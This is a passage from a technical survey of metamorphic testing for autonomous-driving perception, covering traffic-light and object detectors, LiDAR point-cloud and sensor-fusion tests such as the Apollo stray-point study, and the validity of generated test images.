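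Valle and colleagues tested robot arms that follow written instructions, and compared the arm's path before and after a change such as dimmer light or an extra object on the table. They instead chose their tolerances from a preliminary analysis, setting 0.1 m, 0.2 m and 0.3 m near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances. Of 9,320 pairs, 7,182 (77%) violated the relation at 0.1 m, 4,510 (48%) at 0.2 m and 2,300 (25%) at 0.3 m. Rates of roughly 80%, 50% and 20% were to be expected from these tolerances, whatever the quality of the robots. A violation rate is more informative about a module if the tolerance comes from a requirement, such as the largest position error the planner can handle.

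### Relations that expect a matching change

Traffic lights suit relations of this kind, because the tester can change a light's colour or position and knows exactly how the detection should change. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, use both kinds of relation on detectors that find traffic lights and read their state. For a detector m, an image i and a transformation τ, the relations are

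- for weather and camera effects: m[τ(i)] = m[i];
- for changes to the lights themselves: m[τ(i)] = τ(m[i]).

The first formula covers rain, snow, fog, lens flare, overexposure, underexposure and motion blur. The second covers changing a light's colour, moving it, adding one, rotating one and making the lights smaller. (Adding a light belongs to the extended kind in the table above.)

To change a traffic light's colour, the program cuts the light out of the image, fills the gap, and swaps red and green. It then flips the cut-out upside down, so that the red bulb stays on top, and blends it back in. It changes every red and green light in the image at once, so two lights that matched before still match. Yellow lights stay as they are, and a "stop left" arrow becomes a "go left" arrow.

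To move a light, the program shifts it sideways by the width of its box. The old and new boxes then touch without overlapping, so a detector that still reports the old position has an IoU of zero. To rotate a light, the program gives it a quarter turn about its centre, so a box 20 pixels wide and 50 high becomes 50 wide and 20 high. The two boxes share 400 of the 1,600 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.25, so a detector that reports the old box fails there too.

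The tester has to calculate the expected output as carefully as the image. *TigAug* imitates a greater distance by adding a border to the picture, filling it and shrinking the result to the original size. If a picture 1,280 pixels wide is widened by 320 pixels, a light 20 pixels wide should shrink to 20 × 1,280/1,600 = 16 pixels. If the border is equally wide on both sides, a light centred at x = 200 should also move to (200 + 160) × 0.8 = 288. The formula printed in *TigAug* uses the width of the light's bounding box instead of the width of the picture, which gives about 1 pixel, and it leaves the centre unchanged. A tester who copied it would mark correct detections as wrong. The program itself presumably gets this right, since scaling lowered the scores less than any other transformation.

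Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two public traffic-light datasets, LISA and Bosch. TigAug starts from labelled images and updates the labels to match each changed image, so they could score the follow-up outputs against labels and report the drop in mAP instead of the number of violations. The average drop was 39.8%. YOLOv5, one of the two strongest detectors, fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on LISA. Rotating the lights lowered mAP by 63.9%, motion blur by 63.5%, fog by 50.3% and scaling by 17.1%. The detectors missed lights, reported the wrong state, and sometimes mistook a car's rear light for a traffic light. Some of the drop comes from unrealistic follow-up images, which a later section discusses.

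Lu and colleagues measure equality by averaging mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. With the source output as the reference, the darkened two-car image would score 0.65. Both cars match at the four lowest thresholds, only car A matches at the next five, and neither matches at 0.95, so the average is (4 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 0)/10. Hardly any pair of outputs would score 1, so a tester who uses this measure has to choose the lowest score that still counts as equal.

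### Relations that expect one more object

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, introduced MetaOD, which pastes an object into a photograph and checks whether the detector still reports what it reported before. It works in four steps:

1. Cut objects out of a large collection of photographs with a segmentation model, and discard the smallest 90%.
2. For a class that already appears in the source image, say birds, pick the cut-out bird that looks most like the birds there, and resize it to their average size.
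3. Paste it close to an existing object without covering any object.
4. If the detector makes an error, move the pasted object towards the middle of the group of objects, and keep the new positions that still cause an error.

The relation is

d(i′) − o = d(i),

where i′ is the image with the pasted object and o is the detection of that object. MetaOD removes o before comparing, because a detector might miss a pasted bird only because it looks pasted. The test therefore covers only the objects that were in the photograph from the start.

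Wang and Su tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public models. MetaOD made 292,206 images, and 38,345 of them (13.1%) caused an error. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across detectors. The rates are more useful than the counts because detectors that find more objects take more tests. MetaOD makes ten images for each object that the detector finds in the source, and then makes more from those that cause errors. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after MetaOD added another vehicle. Placing the new object near an existing one caused more errors than placing it at random. In a pilot with 14,850 images for each method, the first caused 2,529 errors and the second 1,454.

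MetaOD treats the source output as the labels and passes a pair only if the mAP is 100%, but a pair can pass even when the detector reports an object that does not exist. Suppose the detector finds cars A and B again, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.48, and also reports a nonexistent third car with a confidence of 0.35. Average precision ranks boxes by confidence, and both real cars rank above the false one, so the AP is 100% and the pair passes. If the false car had a confidence of 0.55, it would rank above car B, and the AP would fall to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 83%. To catch every false car, the tester has to match the two lists of boxes one to one and fail the pair if any box is left over.

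### Retraining on the follow-up images

All three projects also trained detectors or steering networks on their follow-up images, but only Wang and Su picked out the images that had caused errors.

| | Added training images | Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest (Epoch) | Random 66% of the fog and rain images | Other fog images | MSE 0.18 | 0.10 |
| | | Other rain images | MSE 0.13 | 0.07 |
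| | | Unchanged images | MSE 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MetaOD | 900 images that caused errors | 100 real images | mAP 9.3 | 10.5 |
| | 900 images, regardless of errors | 100 real images | mAP 9.3 | 8.6 |
| TigAug (average) | Random 20% of the changed images | Changed images | | mAP 67.5% higher |
| | | Unchanged images | | About the same |

The MetaOD experiment is the only one that tests whether failing images are more useful for training than other follow-up images. Training on failing images gave an mAP 1.9 points higher, though the test set had only 100 images. Wang and Su reused the original photograph's labels for each training image, so the pasted object had no label and training treated it as background. Detectors trained on KITTI's incomplete labels learned to leave out distant cars in the same way. Labelling the pasted objects would be easy, since the program set their positions, and might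 have produced a larger gain.

The DeepTest and TigAug results show that a network handles artificial fog better after training on artificial fog. DeepTest also split a single recorded drive at random into training and test images, so many test images were probably near copies of training images. TigAug's gain was largest for rotated lights, probably because few lights in the original training data had that orientation. A tester should keep some transformations out of the training set. Otherwise, the next round of tests only measures how well the network learned the transformations it was trained on.

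### How many relations to use

Each relation requires another run of the module on every image, so it would help to drop redundant ones. One relation subsumes another if every image that violates the second also violates the first. Duran and colleagues looked for such pairs among the rules in their pose-estimation tests, which used 122 settings for transformations such as rotation, blur, resolution and colour. For each original image and its transformed version, they measured error as the median distance between the expected and reported landmarks, divided by a body measurement such as shoulder width. They set the error to infinity if the software found a person in only one of the two images.

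They found no relation that could reliably replace another, and the overlap between relations differed greatly between their two datasets. Strong motion blur missed some failures that weaker blur exposed. Of the 55,775 frames from a sign-language dataset, 43,779 failed at least one setting at a tolerance of 0.7, and 23,192 of those failed exactly one, so a tester who had dropped that setting would have passed the frame. It is therefore better to keep both mild and strong versions of a transformation and save computing time by testing fewer near-identical frames.

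Duran and colleagues also compared their relations with ordinary labels on 835 film stills. At wider tolerances, more images failed a relation than failed against their label. This difference overstates the advantage of the relations, since an image had up to 122 chances to fail a relation and only one to fail against its label. The more useful result is that each method found failures that the other missed.

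### Relations written by language models

Thinking of relations takes expertise, but a language model can suggest some in seconds. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, asked GPT-4 for eight relations for a driving perception program that takes images and point clouds. GPT-4 suggested changing the image's brightness, its scale, the camera angle, the background, the density of the point cloud and the sensor noise, as well as hiding part of an object and adding a new one. People with several years' experience of metamorphic testing then scored the relations on seven criteria, for a total of up to 19 points.

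| | Correctness (of 3) | Clarity (of 3) | Feasibility (of 3) | Total (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 14.4 |
| A GPT-4 evaluator | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 16.9 |

The evaluator, GPT-4 with the scoring rules in its instructions, gave full marks for correctness to the relations for all nine programs in the study, while the experts gave full marks to none. A tester who uses a model to write relations should therefore not rely on the same model to approve them.

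For the driving and traffic programs, the experts' main complaint was vague wording. One of the perception relations states that sensor noise should "predictably degrade performance without drastic errors", which is too vague for a program to check. Another states that turning the camera should not cause missed objects, which is false if the turn moves a car out of the picture. Each relation still needs an exact expected output, a tolerance and the conditions under which it holds. Zhang and colleagues' example of a well-targeted relation is that adding noise should not reduce the number of obstacles detected in the region of interest, which is close to Zhou and Sun's LiDAR test in the next section.

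The experts scored the text of the relations, not how many faults the relations would find in a detector. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, which would probably write more precise relations. The experts rated the novelty of GPT-4's eight relations at 1.9 out of 3 on average, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as some innovative elements but no groundbreaking originality.

### Missing the same object in both images

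Suppose a cyclist is waiting between cars A and B, and the detector reports only the two cars in both the original image and the darkened one. The test passes at every tolerance because the two lists agree. The relation compares d(i) with d(t(i)) and does not use the true object list, so it cannot catch an error that is the same in both outputs. The test also passes if the detector calls a van a car both times, or if it reports a pedestrian who is not there in both images.

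Duran and colleagues acknowledge that software that finds no landmarks in either image violates none of their rules, although every image in their two datasets shows a person. MetaOD would not test a detector that finds nothing, because the number of images MetaOD makes depends on the number of objects the detector finds. Leaving the pasted object out of the comparison also excludes the only object the tester can be sure is present.

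Labels for the source images close part of this gap. Valle and colleagues started only from the 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task. A tester of a detector can do the same by keeping only source images for which the output matches the labels. If an object then disappears from the follow-up output, the tester knows that this output is the wrong one. One labelled image can also produce a test for each of TigAug's twelve transformations. But this selection discards the images on which the detector already fails, so the tester has to report those failures separately.

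Without labels, a tester can include transformations that make objects easier to detect, such as brightening a night scene or enlarging the far end of the road. If the detector finds a cyclist only in the brighter version, the outputs differ and the test exposes the miss. The test cannot expose the miss if the detector fails to find the cyclist in every version.

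## Writing metamorphic relations for point clouds and combined sensors

A metamorphic test of a LiDAR detector follows the same steps as a test with camera images, but the follow-up input is harder to make. A darkened photograph still looks like something a camera could have taken, but if a tester moves one car's points 20 m farther from the scanner, no scanner could have returned the result, because the car now has too many points for its distance and its old shadow is still on the ground.

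### What a changed point cloud has to respect

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses at fixed angles and usually records one point where each pulse first hits something. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the scanner used to record KITTI, has 64 lasers spread over 26.8 degrees vertically, about 0.43 degrees apart on average. Each rotation returns 100,000 to 120,000 points, so neighbouring points from the same laser are roughly 0.2 degrees apart.

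These angles determine how many points an object gets. For a flat shape of height h and width w at distance R, the number is about

h × w / (R² × 0.0075 × 0.0035),

where the last two numbers are the angles in radians. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 60 cm wide gets about 390 points at 10 m and 16 at 50 m. A tester who copies the nearer pedestrian and pastes it in at 50 m therefore gives the detector about 25 times too many points. Even a shift of one metre matters near the car. From 10 m to 11 m the number of points should fall by 17%, but from 40 m to 41 m by only 5%. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) keeps its object shifts below 1 m and its rotations below 10 degrees, which limits this error without removing it.

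The points also lie on rings, one for each laser. To imitate a 32-laser scanner using a scan from a 64-laser one, the tester should remove every second ring, because removing half the points at random leaves a pattern that no scanner produces.

A solid object hides whatever is behind it from the sensor. A car 1.8 m wide and 10 m away hides a strip 5.4 m wide at 30 m. A tester who inserts that car must also remove the points in the strip, and remove any pedestrian there from the expected output. If the tester deletes a car instead, the empty strip needs ground points, although the car may have hidden an object there.

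Each point also has an intensity, the strength of the returned light, which detectors use as an input. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a robustness test of six LiDAR detectors, gives each added point the intensity of the nearest real one. Dark paint and glass return less light, so some of their points are missing from the scan.

| Change | What has to change with it | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the whole scan about the vertical axis | Any map the module uses | The source output, turned by the same angle |
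| Move one car | Its points, computed again for the new distance and angle, and its shadow | The source output with one box moved |
| Insert a car | Points behind it disappear | The source output plus the car, minus anything it hides |
| Delete a car | Ground and hidden objects fill its shadow | The source output minus the car, plus anything it hid |
| Add noise or remove a few points | Nothing | The source output |

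### Stray points and vanishing obstacles in Baidu Apollo

The best-known test of this kind needed almost none of this care. In 2018, Zhou and Sun tested the LiDAR module of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The module first uses a detailed map to discard every point outside the region of interest, meaning the roads and junctions where a car can drive. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and a third step draws a box around each one. Zhou and Sun tested these three steps but not the tracker that follows them.

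Their relation comes from Apollo's own documentation. If the filter discards everything outside the region of interest, then a few extra points out there, such as dust or an insect 100 m away, must not make an obstacle on the road disappear. With O as the set of obstacles in the original frame and O′ as the set in the changed frame, the relation is

O ⊆ O′.

For each test they drew 1,000 random frames from a recording that Baidu engineers had made in September 2017 with an HDL-64E. They scattered n points at random outside the region of interest, with heights and intensities between the lowest and highest values in the frame. Many of these points must have been physically impossible, for example behind a wall, but the test still works because the filter should discard impossible points too.

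| Added points | Frame pairs | Pairs with fewer obstacles afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

Each frame had more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1%. In one frame, adding 1,000 points made Apollo stop detecting three cars, and in another, adding ten points made it stop detecting a pedestrian. Apollo lost obstacles of all four types, most often cars, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects.

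Zhou and Sun stated the relation as O ⊆ O′ but, to keep the program simple, compared only the number of obstacles and counted a violation when |O| > |O′|. If Apollo finds two cars and a pedestrian in the original frame, and two cars and a phantom obstacle in the changed one, both counts are three and the pair passes, even though the pedestrian is missing. The true share of pairs that violate O ⊆ O′ is therefore at least as high as the table shows, and perhaps much higher.

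A drop in the count does not always mean that a real obstacle vanished, either. If Apollo first reports one truck as two boxes and then correctly as one, the count falls even though the output has improved. Matching the two lists one to one, as is done for MetaOD's output, avoids both problems.

The experiment also had no baseline, such as the identity relation from the previous section, so random variation between runs might explain some of the violations. Zhou and Sun report 6,000 runs, one for each of the 3,000 original and 3,000 changed frames, so no unchanged frame was run twice. The growth in violations across the series in the table makes up for most of this gap. Random variation should cause about as many violations in each series, so even if it caused all 27 in the first, about 94 would remain in the second and 308 in the third. The doubt is mainly about the first series' 2.7% figure,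 which is the basis for the most striking claim, that ten points can hide a pedestrian.

Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which drew wide attention to their result, although Uber used different software. On 19 March the Apollo team confirmed that the loss of obstacles "might happen" and suggested training the network on such altered data. Missing an obstacle in a single frame may not affect the planner, because a tracker may keep the obstacle for a moment. The test did not include the tracker. It still found a real fault, because the module did not do what its documentation described.

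### Weather and geometric changes

Later tools changed the whole scene or the obstacles themselves. LiRTest (Guo, Feng and Chen, 2022) applies affine transformations (shifts, rotations and scaling) and simulated weather. As with images, rain should not change the list of detected objects, and a geometric change should transform the boxes in the same way. LiRTest found errors in several 3D detectors, and training on its output improved their precision. *MetaLiDAR* (2024) applies metamorphic testing to LiDAR-based driving systems, also to avoid the cost of collecting and labelling point clouds by hand.

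Such changes are now routine. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses 31 LiDAR perturbations from two existing collections. They include weather, missing lasers, sparser point clouds, shear, scaling, rotation and misalignment between sensors.

As noted at the beginning of this section, moving an object's points is not the same as moving the object. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* compares the two approaches. Its tool, V2XGen, moves a car by deleting it, filling the gap, and computing new points at the new position. The comparison tool shifts, turns and scales objects as LiRTest does, deletes an object by only removing its points, and inserts objects with a method described below. The paper measures realism with the Fréchet range distance, which compares a network's internal activations on altered and real point clouds. Lower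 values mean the point clouds are more similar.

| | V2XGen | Comparison tool |
|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real dataset, one change per scene | 186.6 | 199.5 |
| V2V4Real dataset, three changes | 232.2 | 281.2 |
| V2X-Real dataset, one change | 24.7 | 52.5 |
| V2X-Real dataset, three changes | 65.6 | 79.8 |

Recomputing the points helps in every row, but realism still falls with each added change. One or two careful changes per scene probably make a better test than a long chain.

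### Inserting one car into both the image and the point cloud

Many modules combine a camera and a LiDAR, and tests of these modules have to change both inputs consistently. If a test adds a car only to the image, the inputs conflict in a way that real sensors seldom would, and a failure may not be evidence of a fault in the module.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, built MultiTest to keep the two consistent. It works in six steps:

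1. Choose one of 1,674 3D car models.
2. Find the road in the point cloud with a segmentation network, and pick a position and heading there. Reject the position if the car would collide with anything.
3. Simulate the scanner, with the settings of the one that made the recording. The program sends out a ray for each laser pulse, keeps the first point where it hits the car, drops a few points at random and adds a little noise.
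4. Render the same car from the camera's position, and adjust its colours to match the photograph.
5. Remove the points and pixels that the new car hides, and let nearer objects hide the new car.
6. Run the module and compare.

The module should report what it reported before, plus the new car. MetaOD, the image tool from the previous section, also inserts objects but leaves them out of the comparison. Gao and colleagues require the module to find the inserted object, which is fair if the insertion is realistic. They exclude any object that the new car hides by more than 90%, but an object hidden by 85% still counts, even though missing it may be excusable.

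They measured consistency by projecting the inserted car's 3D box into the image and computing its IoU with the car's box there. The average was 0.82 for MultiTest. It was 0.01 for a combination of MetaOD and *TauLiM*, a tool that adds objects to point clouds, so the camera and the LiDAR almost never showed the new car in the same place. Copying a car's pixels and points from another recording gave 0.30, because a photograph of a car cannot be turned to match a new heading.

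Gao and colleagues tested three modules that combine LiDAR and cameras, one that uses only LiDAR, and one that uses only cameras, starting from 200 KITTI scenes. The table gives the drop in AP for 3D boxes. In the guided version, MultiTest tries several positions and keeps a scene only if the module's errors get worse.

| Module | How it combines the sensors | Random insertion | Guided insertion |
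|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | Merges them inside the network | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| CLOCs | Merges the finished detections | 5.8 | 22.6 |
| FConv | Uses image boxes to select points | 20.3 | 32.3 |
| Second | LiDAR only | 9.2 | 26.0 |

With guided insertion, the modules missed 108 objects on average, reported 50 that did not exist and misplaced about 36. FConv was affected most, probably because it never processes the points of a car that it fails to detect in the image. Inserting cars at random had little effect on EPNet.

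The guided results show how far a search can degrade a module's performance, since the search discards scenes the module handles well. The random column is the better estimate of how a module handles one more car in traffic. MultiTest also guides its search with KITTI's labels, so it is not label-free in this form. A tester without labels could use the module's original output instead.

MultiTest adopts AP from LiRTest and MetaOD as its criterion for equality, but a phantom with low confidence can leave AP unchanged. AP also gives a distant car the same weight as one directly ahead. *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing* (Speth, 2025) develops safety-focused oracles for LiDAR detectors.

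Retraining on 200 guided scenes raised the average AP on other generated scenes from 69.1 to 86.2, while retraining on scenes from MetaOD and TauLiM raised it only to 70.0. As with artificial fog, this shows that a network can learn to handle inserted cars, but not that it handles real traffic better.

### Cars that share their point clouds

Some cars share sensor data, so one can report a pedestrian whom a truck hides from another. A test scene for these cars contains several point clouds of the same street, and an inserted car has to look right in each. V2XGen converts the new car's position into each vehicle's coordinates, simulates each vehicle's scanner, and computes the shadows separately for each viewpoint. It places the new car only where, for at least one of the other vehicles, less than 90% of the car is hidden.

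Under the relation from the first section, the receiving car's object list should gain an inserted vehicle or lose a deleted one, and otherwise stay the same. Deletion takes more work because the deleted vehicle's shadow must be filled in every point cloud. V2XGen rebuilds the road surface from the surrounding points and simulates a laser scan of it. For each labelled object that the deleted vehicle partly hid, V2XGen puts a model of the same size in the object's place and simulates a new scan. An object that was hidden from all vehicles has no label, so it stays missing.

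V2XGen then discards a changed scene if none of the vehicles can detect the changed object with its own detector alone. This filter removes unrealistic insertions. It also gives the relation a sensible basis, because the shared system should find any object that one car can find by itself. However, the test never includes an object that every single-car detector misses, even if the combined data would reveal it.

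The tests covered six systems on two datasets. One merges raw point clouds, one merges finished detections, and four (V2VNet, V2X-ViT, AttFusion and F-Cooper) merge intermediate network features. The table gives the range across the systems. Guided scenes are the top 15% by a score for hidden and distant missed objects.

| | Missed, of objects at least partly hidden from the receiving car | Missed, of objects more than 50 m away |
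|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real, random scenes | 16% to 27% | 13% to 30% |
| V2V4Real, guided scenes | 31% to 45% | 26% to 40% |
| V2X-Real, random scenes | 32% to 65% | 73% to 89% |
| V2X-Real, guided scenes | 52% to 78% | 82% to 90% |

CooTest, an earlier testing method that focuses on bad weather and faulty communication, produced about the same miss rates on V2V4Real as the random scenes. Selecting scenes for occlusion and distance finds more of the failures that data sharing should prevent.

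These rates count every missed object, including those the system had already missed before V2XGen changed the scene, so they are not violation rates. To measure an insertion's effect, a tester has to compare the system's results for each object before and after. V2XGen also assumes that every car knows its position and heading exactly. Real cars estimate both, so a separate relation could require that a small position error leaves the object list unchanged.

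### Noise that the sensor's manual allows

A failure in simulated fog or with a strangely placed car invites the objection that the input was unrealistic. Pham, Yang and Yang (2025), in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, avoid most of this objection by making changes that a working sensor could produce. Their framework, SORBET, takes the size of its changes from scanner manuals and from measurements of how colour affects the number of points:

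- Range error moves points by at most 2 cm in total. The manuals of three popular scanners allow 2, 5 and 10 cm. SORBET moves all points, only those on obstacles, or all points on an obstacle in the same direction.
- Point removal deletes one point in 10,000.
- Lower reflectivity deletes 60% of each obstacle's points, roughly the difference between a white and a black car. Higher reflectivity adds 67%.
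- Distance error moves an obstacle's points by up to 2.5 cm within 30 m, 4 cm from 30 to 60 m, and 8 cm beyond.

The recorded points already contain the sensor's own error, and the change to the frames adds a second error. If each is 2 cm, the total is at most 4 cm, which is within the 5 cm limit in the HDL-64E's manual.

Pham and colleagues ran five detectors on 3,769 KITTI frames and on 15 changed versions of each. They used KITTI's labels to match obstacles and counted those whose detection changed. This kept a false detection from offsetting a lost car in the count, which was possible in the Apollo test of 2018. The figures for point removal come from the earlier version, *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts* (2024).

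| Detector | Obstacles found in unchanged frames | 2 cm error on all points | One point in 10,000 removed | 60% of obstacle points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN (2019) | 13,047 | 13.7% to 17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| PointPillar (2019) | 13,296 | 6.0% to 9.6% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 9,777 | 6.4% to 6.8% | 2.5% | 20.1% |
| VoxelRCNN (2020) | 11,908 | 4.9% to 6.4% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED (2023) | 13,064 | 0% to 3.1% | 0% | 9.8% |

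The ranges in the third column cover three random distributions for the error.

Removing one point in 10,000 takes away at most two points per frame, yet it changed 245 of Apollo's detections. Pham and colleagues explain that Apollo adds up the confidence of all points in a region and discards the region if the total is below a threshold, so losing one point can make it miss an obstacle. Seventeen of PointRCNN's detections changed, but four to seven also differed between runs on identical input, so the missing points account for at most a dozen or so. The other three detectors' output did not change.

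The published tables have no such comparison between identical runs for Apollo. The share of Apollo's obstacles whose position shifted by more than 10 cm was 12.5% after at most two points were removed and 13.0% to 13.4% after SORBET had moved the points on obstacles. Two such different changes should not have almost the same effect, so much of the shift may come from variation between runs or from converting Apollo's irregular outlines into boxes. Running the unchanged frames twice would provide the missing comparison, which the 2018 test also lacked.

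The paper reports that detectors amplify a 2 cm error five to eight times, but the median behind this figure includes only boxes that moved more than 10 cm, which is already five times 2 cm. The share of boxes that moved that far is more informative. For error on all points, it ranged from 0% to 1.7% for TED and from 14.1% to 19.1% for PointRCNN. One kind of random error on obstacle points changed no detections by PointPillar, VoxelRCNN or TED in 3,769 frames, while another kind of the same size changed hundreds. Pham and colleagues suggest that points outside the box also influence the detector. A tester who got exactly zero should first check that the changed files differ from the originals.

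The newest detector, TED, was the most stable in every column, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the extra depth information it uses. But TED and VoxelRCNN detect only cars, which are large and collect many points, while PointRCNN and PointPillar also detect pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the apparent progress since 2019 therefore comes from a difference in the task. A fair comparison would count only cars for all five detectors.

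Even TED lost or changed one detection in ten when 60% of the points were removed. Because the number of points falls with the square of the distance, this is equivalent to moving the object 1/√0.4 = 1.58 times as far away. A car at 20 m gets as many points as it would at 32 m, where a good detector should still find it. A pedestrian at 50 m drops from 16 points to about six, and it is less clear that a detector should find one with so few. Reporting the results by distance would separate the two cases.

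After retraining on frames with 60% of obstacle points removed, three detectors found 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles in such frames but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in unchanged ones. Retraining on the 2 cm errors left performance on unchanged frames about the same and cut the number of changed detections by only 0.8% to 10.6%. For VoxelRCNN, a 10.6% cut lowers the rate from 6.4% to about 5.7%.

### What a shifted box does to the predicted path

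A driving system predicts each obstacle's path from its last few positions, so a shifted box can affect the prediction. Pham and colleagues measured the position errors in Apollo's detections within 10 m of the car and added errors of these sizes to correct position histories, either in every frame or in every third frame. In a third variant, they replaced one position with the one from the frame before, as if the detector had missed the obstacle once.

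One study tested Trajectron++, a research network that predicts paths, on 150 scenes from nuScenes. A car in the middle of an average lane has about 0.94 m of clearance to the lane line, so a larger sideways error puts the predicted car over the line and into the next lane.

| Error in the position history | Sideways error of the predicted path |
|---|---|
| Typical shift, average case | Less than 0.16 m |
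| Typical shift (up to 6 cm), worst 1% | Up to 0.16 m at the end of the path |
| One repeated position, average case | 1.82 m along the path |
| One repeated position, worst 1% | 9.77 m at the end of the path |

Shifting a box by a few centimetres hardly matters, but missing the obstacle in a single frame does, because the obstacle then seems to stop and jump. The paper's headline figure of 9.77 m comes from such a missed detection. Testers therefore have reason to give lost objects more weight than shifted boxes when setting a relation's tolerance. A tracker that filled the gap with an estimated position would probably avoid most of the error.

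The group also ran Apollo's own prediction module in a simulator, with another car driving alongside for ten seconds. In the worst cases Apollo stopped briefly for no reason, which delayed the car but did not change its planned path. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, since a shift of about 6 cm in every frame moved the predicted path sideways by 0.79 m, while a shift of 5.9 m moved it by 0.01 m. Apollo's predictions also varied a lot between identical simulations, so Pham and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only about eight similar runs. Before attributing a wrong prediction to a 6 cm shift, a tester should measure how far the predictions from two unchanged runs differ.

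## Telling real failures from false alarms in metamorphic tests

A violated metamorphic relation proves a fault in the module only if the relation holds for that particular pair of inputs. For the sine function, sin(x) = sin(π − x) holds for every x, so every violation is a fault. In perception tests, the relation may not hold because the changed input is unrecognisable or its right answer has changed. For example, a relation that expects the same cars in a foggy version of an image no longer holds once the fog hides one of them.

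A violation can expose a real bug even when the metamorphic relation is faulty. In *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017) rotated the scene around a simulated drone and expected it to fly and land as before, but in some orientations it had trouble landing. They had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow now fell on the landing pad. Because the relation wrongly assumed that only the orientation had changed, the violation alone did not prove that the drone was at fault. But real landing pads lie in shadow too, so the drone's vision system did have a bug, which a sensor less sensitive to light fixed.

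### Recognisable images and unchanged answers

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for a program that names animals. A valid input can look unrealistic, such as an edited photograph that looks fake but still obviously shows a dog.

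Besides being valid, a transformed image must keep its original label. If a test generator changes a handwritten 5 so much that it becomes a clear 6, the image is valid but its label has changed. A classifier (a program that gives each image one label) that answers "6" is correct, but the metamorphic test reports a failure.

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ordinary photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus changes the curves that draw a digit. Each generator started from one class, the digit 5 or pizza, and searched for versions that the classifier no longer put in that class. It produced 100 images per digit task and 20 for the photographs. Two people from a group of 220 labelled each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped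 the images on which the two disagreed.

Two automated checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, classified 84% of the images as valid and matched human judgments 78% of the time. Neither checks whether an image's label has changed, although many labels had. Every image in the study had raised an alarm, so the share of real alarms is the share of images that people found valid multiplied by the share of those that kept their label.

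| Generator | Digits: label kept | Digits: real alarms | House numbers: label kept | House numbers: real alarms | Photographs: label kept | Photographs: real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 75% | 79% | 61% | 94% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 99% | 50% | 48% | 95% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 58% | 9% | 8% | 83% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 53% | 46% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
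| DeepJanus | 93% | 93% | 9% | 5% | Not run | Not run |

The clearest example of false alarms comes from the house-number images that Sinvad generated from 5s. People recognised 90% of them as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still a 5. This is probably because Sinvad's search stops when the classifier changes its answer, and turning the 5 into another digit is one way to make that happen. Earlier work by Riccio and Tonella found that generated failures are more likely to be invalid when the classifier is good, presumably because the search has to change the image more before the classifier's answer changes.

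Some of these figures rest on little data. The assessors disagreed on half of Sinvad's 20 photographs, so its 50% figure is based on the other ten. They also disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers.

### Newer image generators

Better generative models have not removed the problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with three kinds of model on five tasks and had 364 people assess the results. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and a diffusion model turns noise into an image step by step. The table gives the share of alarms in which both assessors placed the image in its original class, for the larger of the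 two search step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

These shares are somewhat low because images on which the assessors disagreed count against the generator. The VAE's results also come from only 14 teddy-bear images and 25 pizza images. Diffusion models did well on photographs, but nearly half of their teddy-bear alarms were unusable. They also needed about two seconds per large photograph, compared with roughly 20 milliseconds for the GAN, which matters when a search generates thousands of images.

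Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger search steps made the images less valid or changed more labels. But they kept the model's internal values within the range seen in training, which their preliminary experiments had shown to be essential. Tighter limits may help further. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 44% of the generated digits when the internal values had no such limit and 80% at the best setting.

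### What carries over to object detectors

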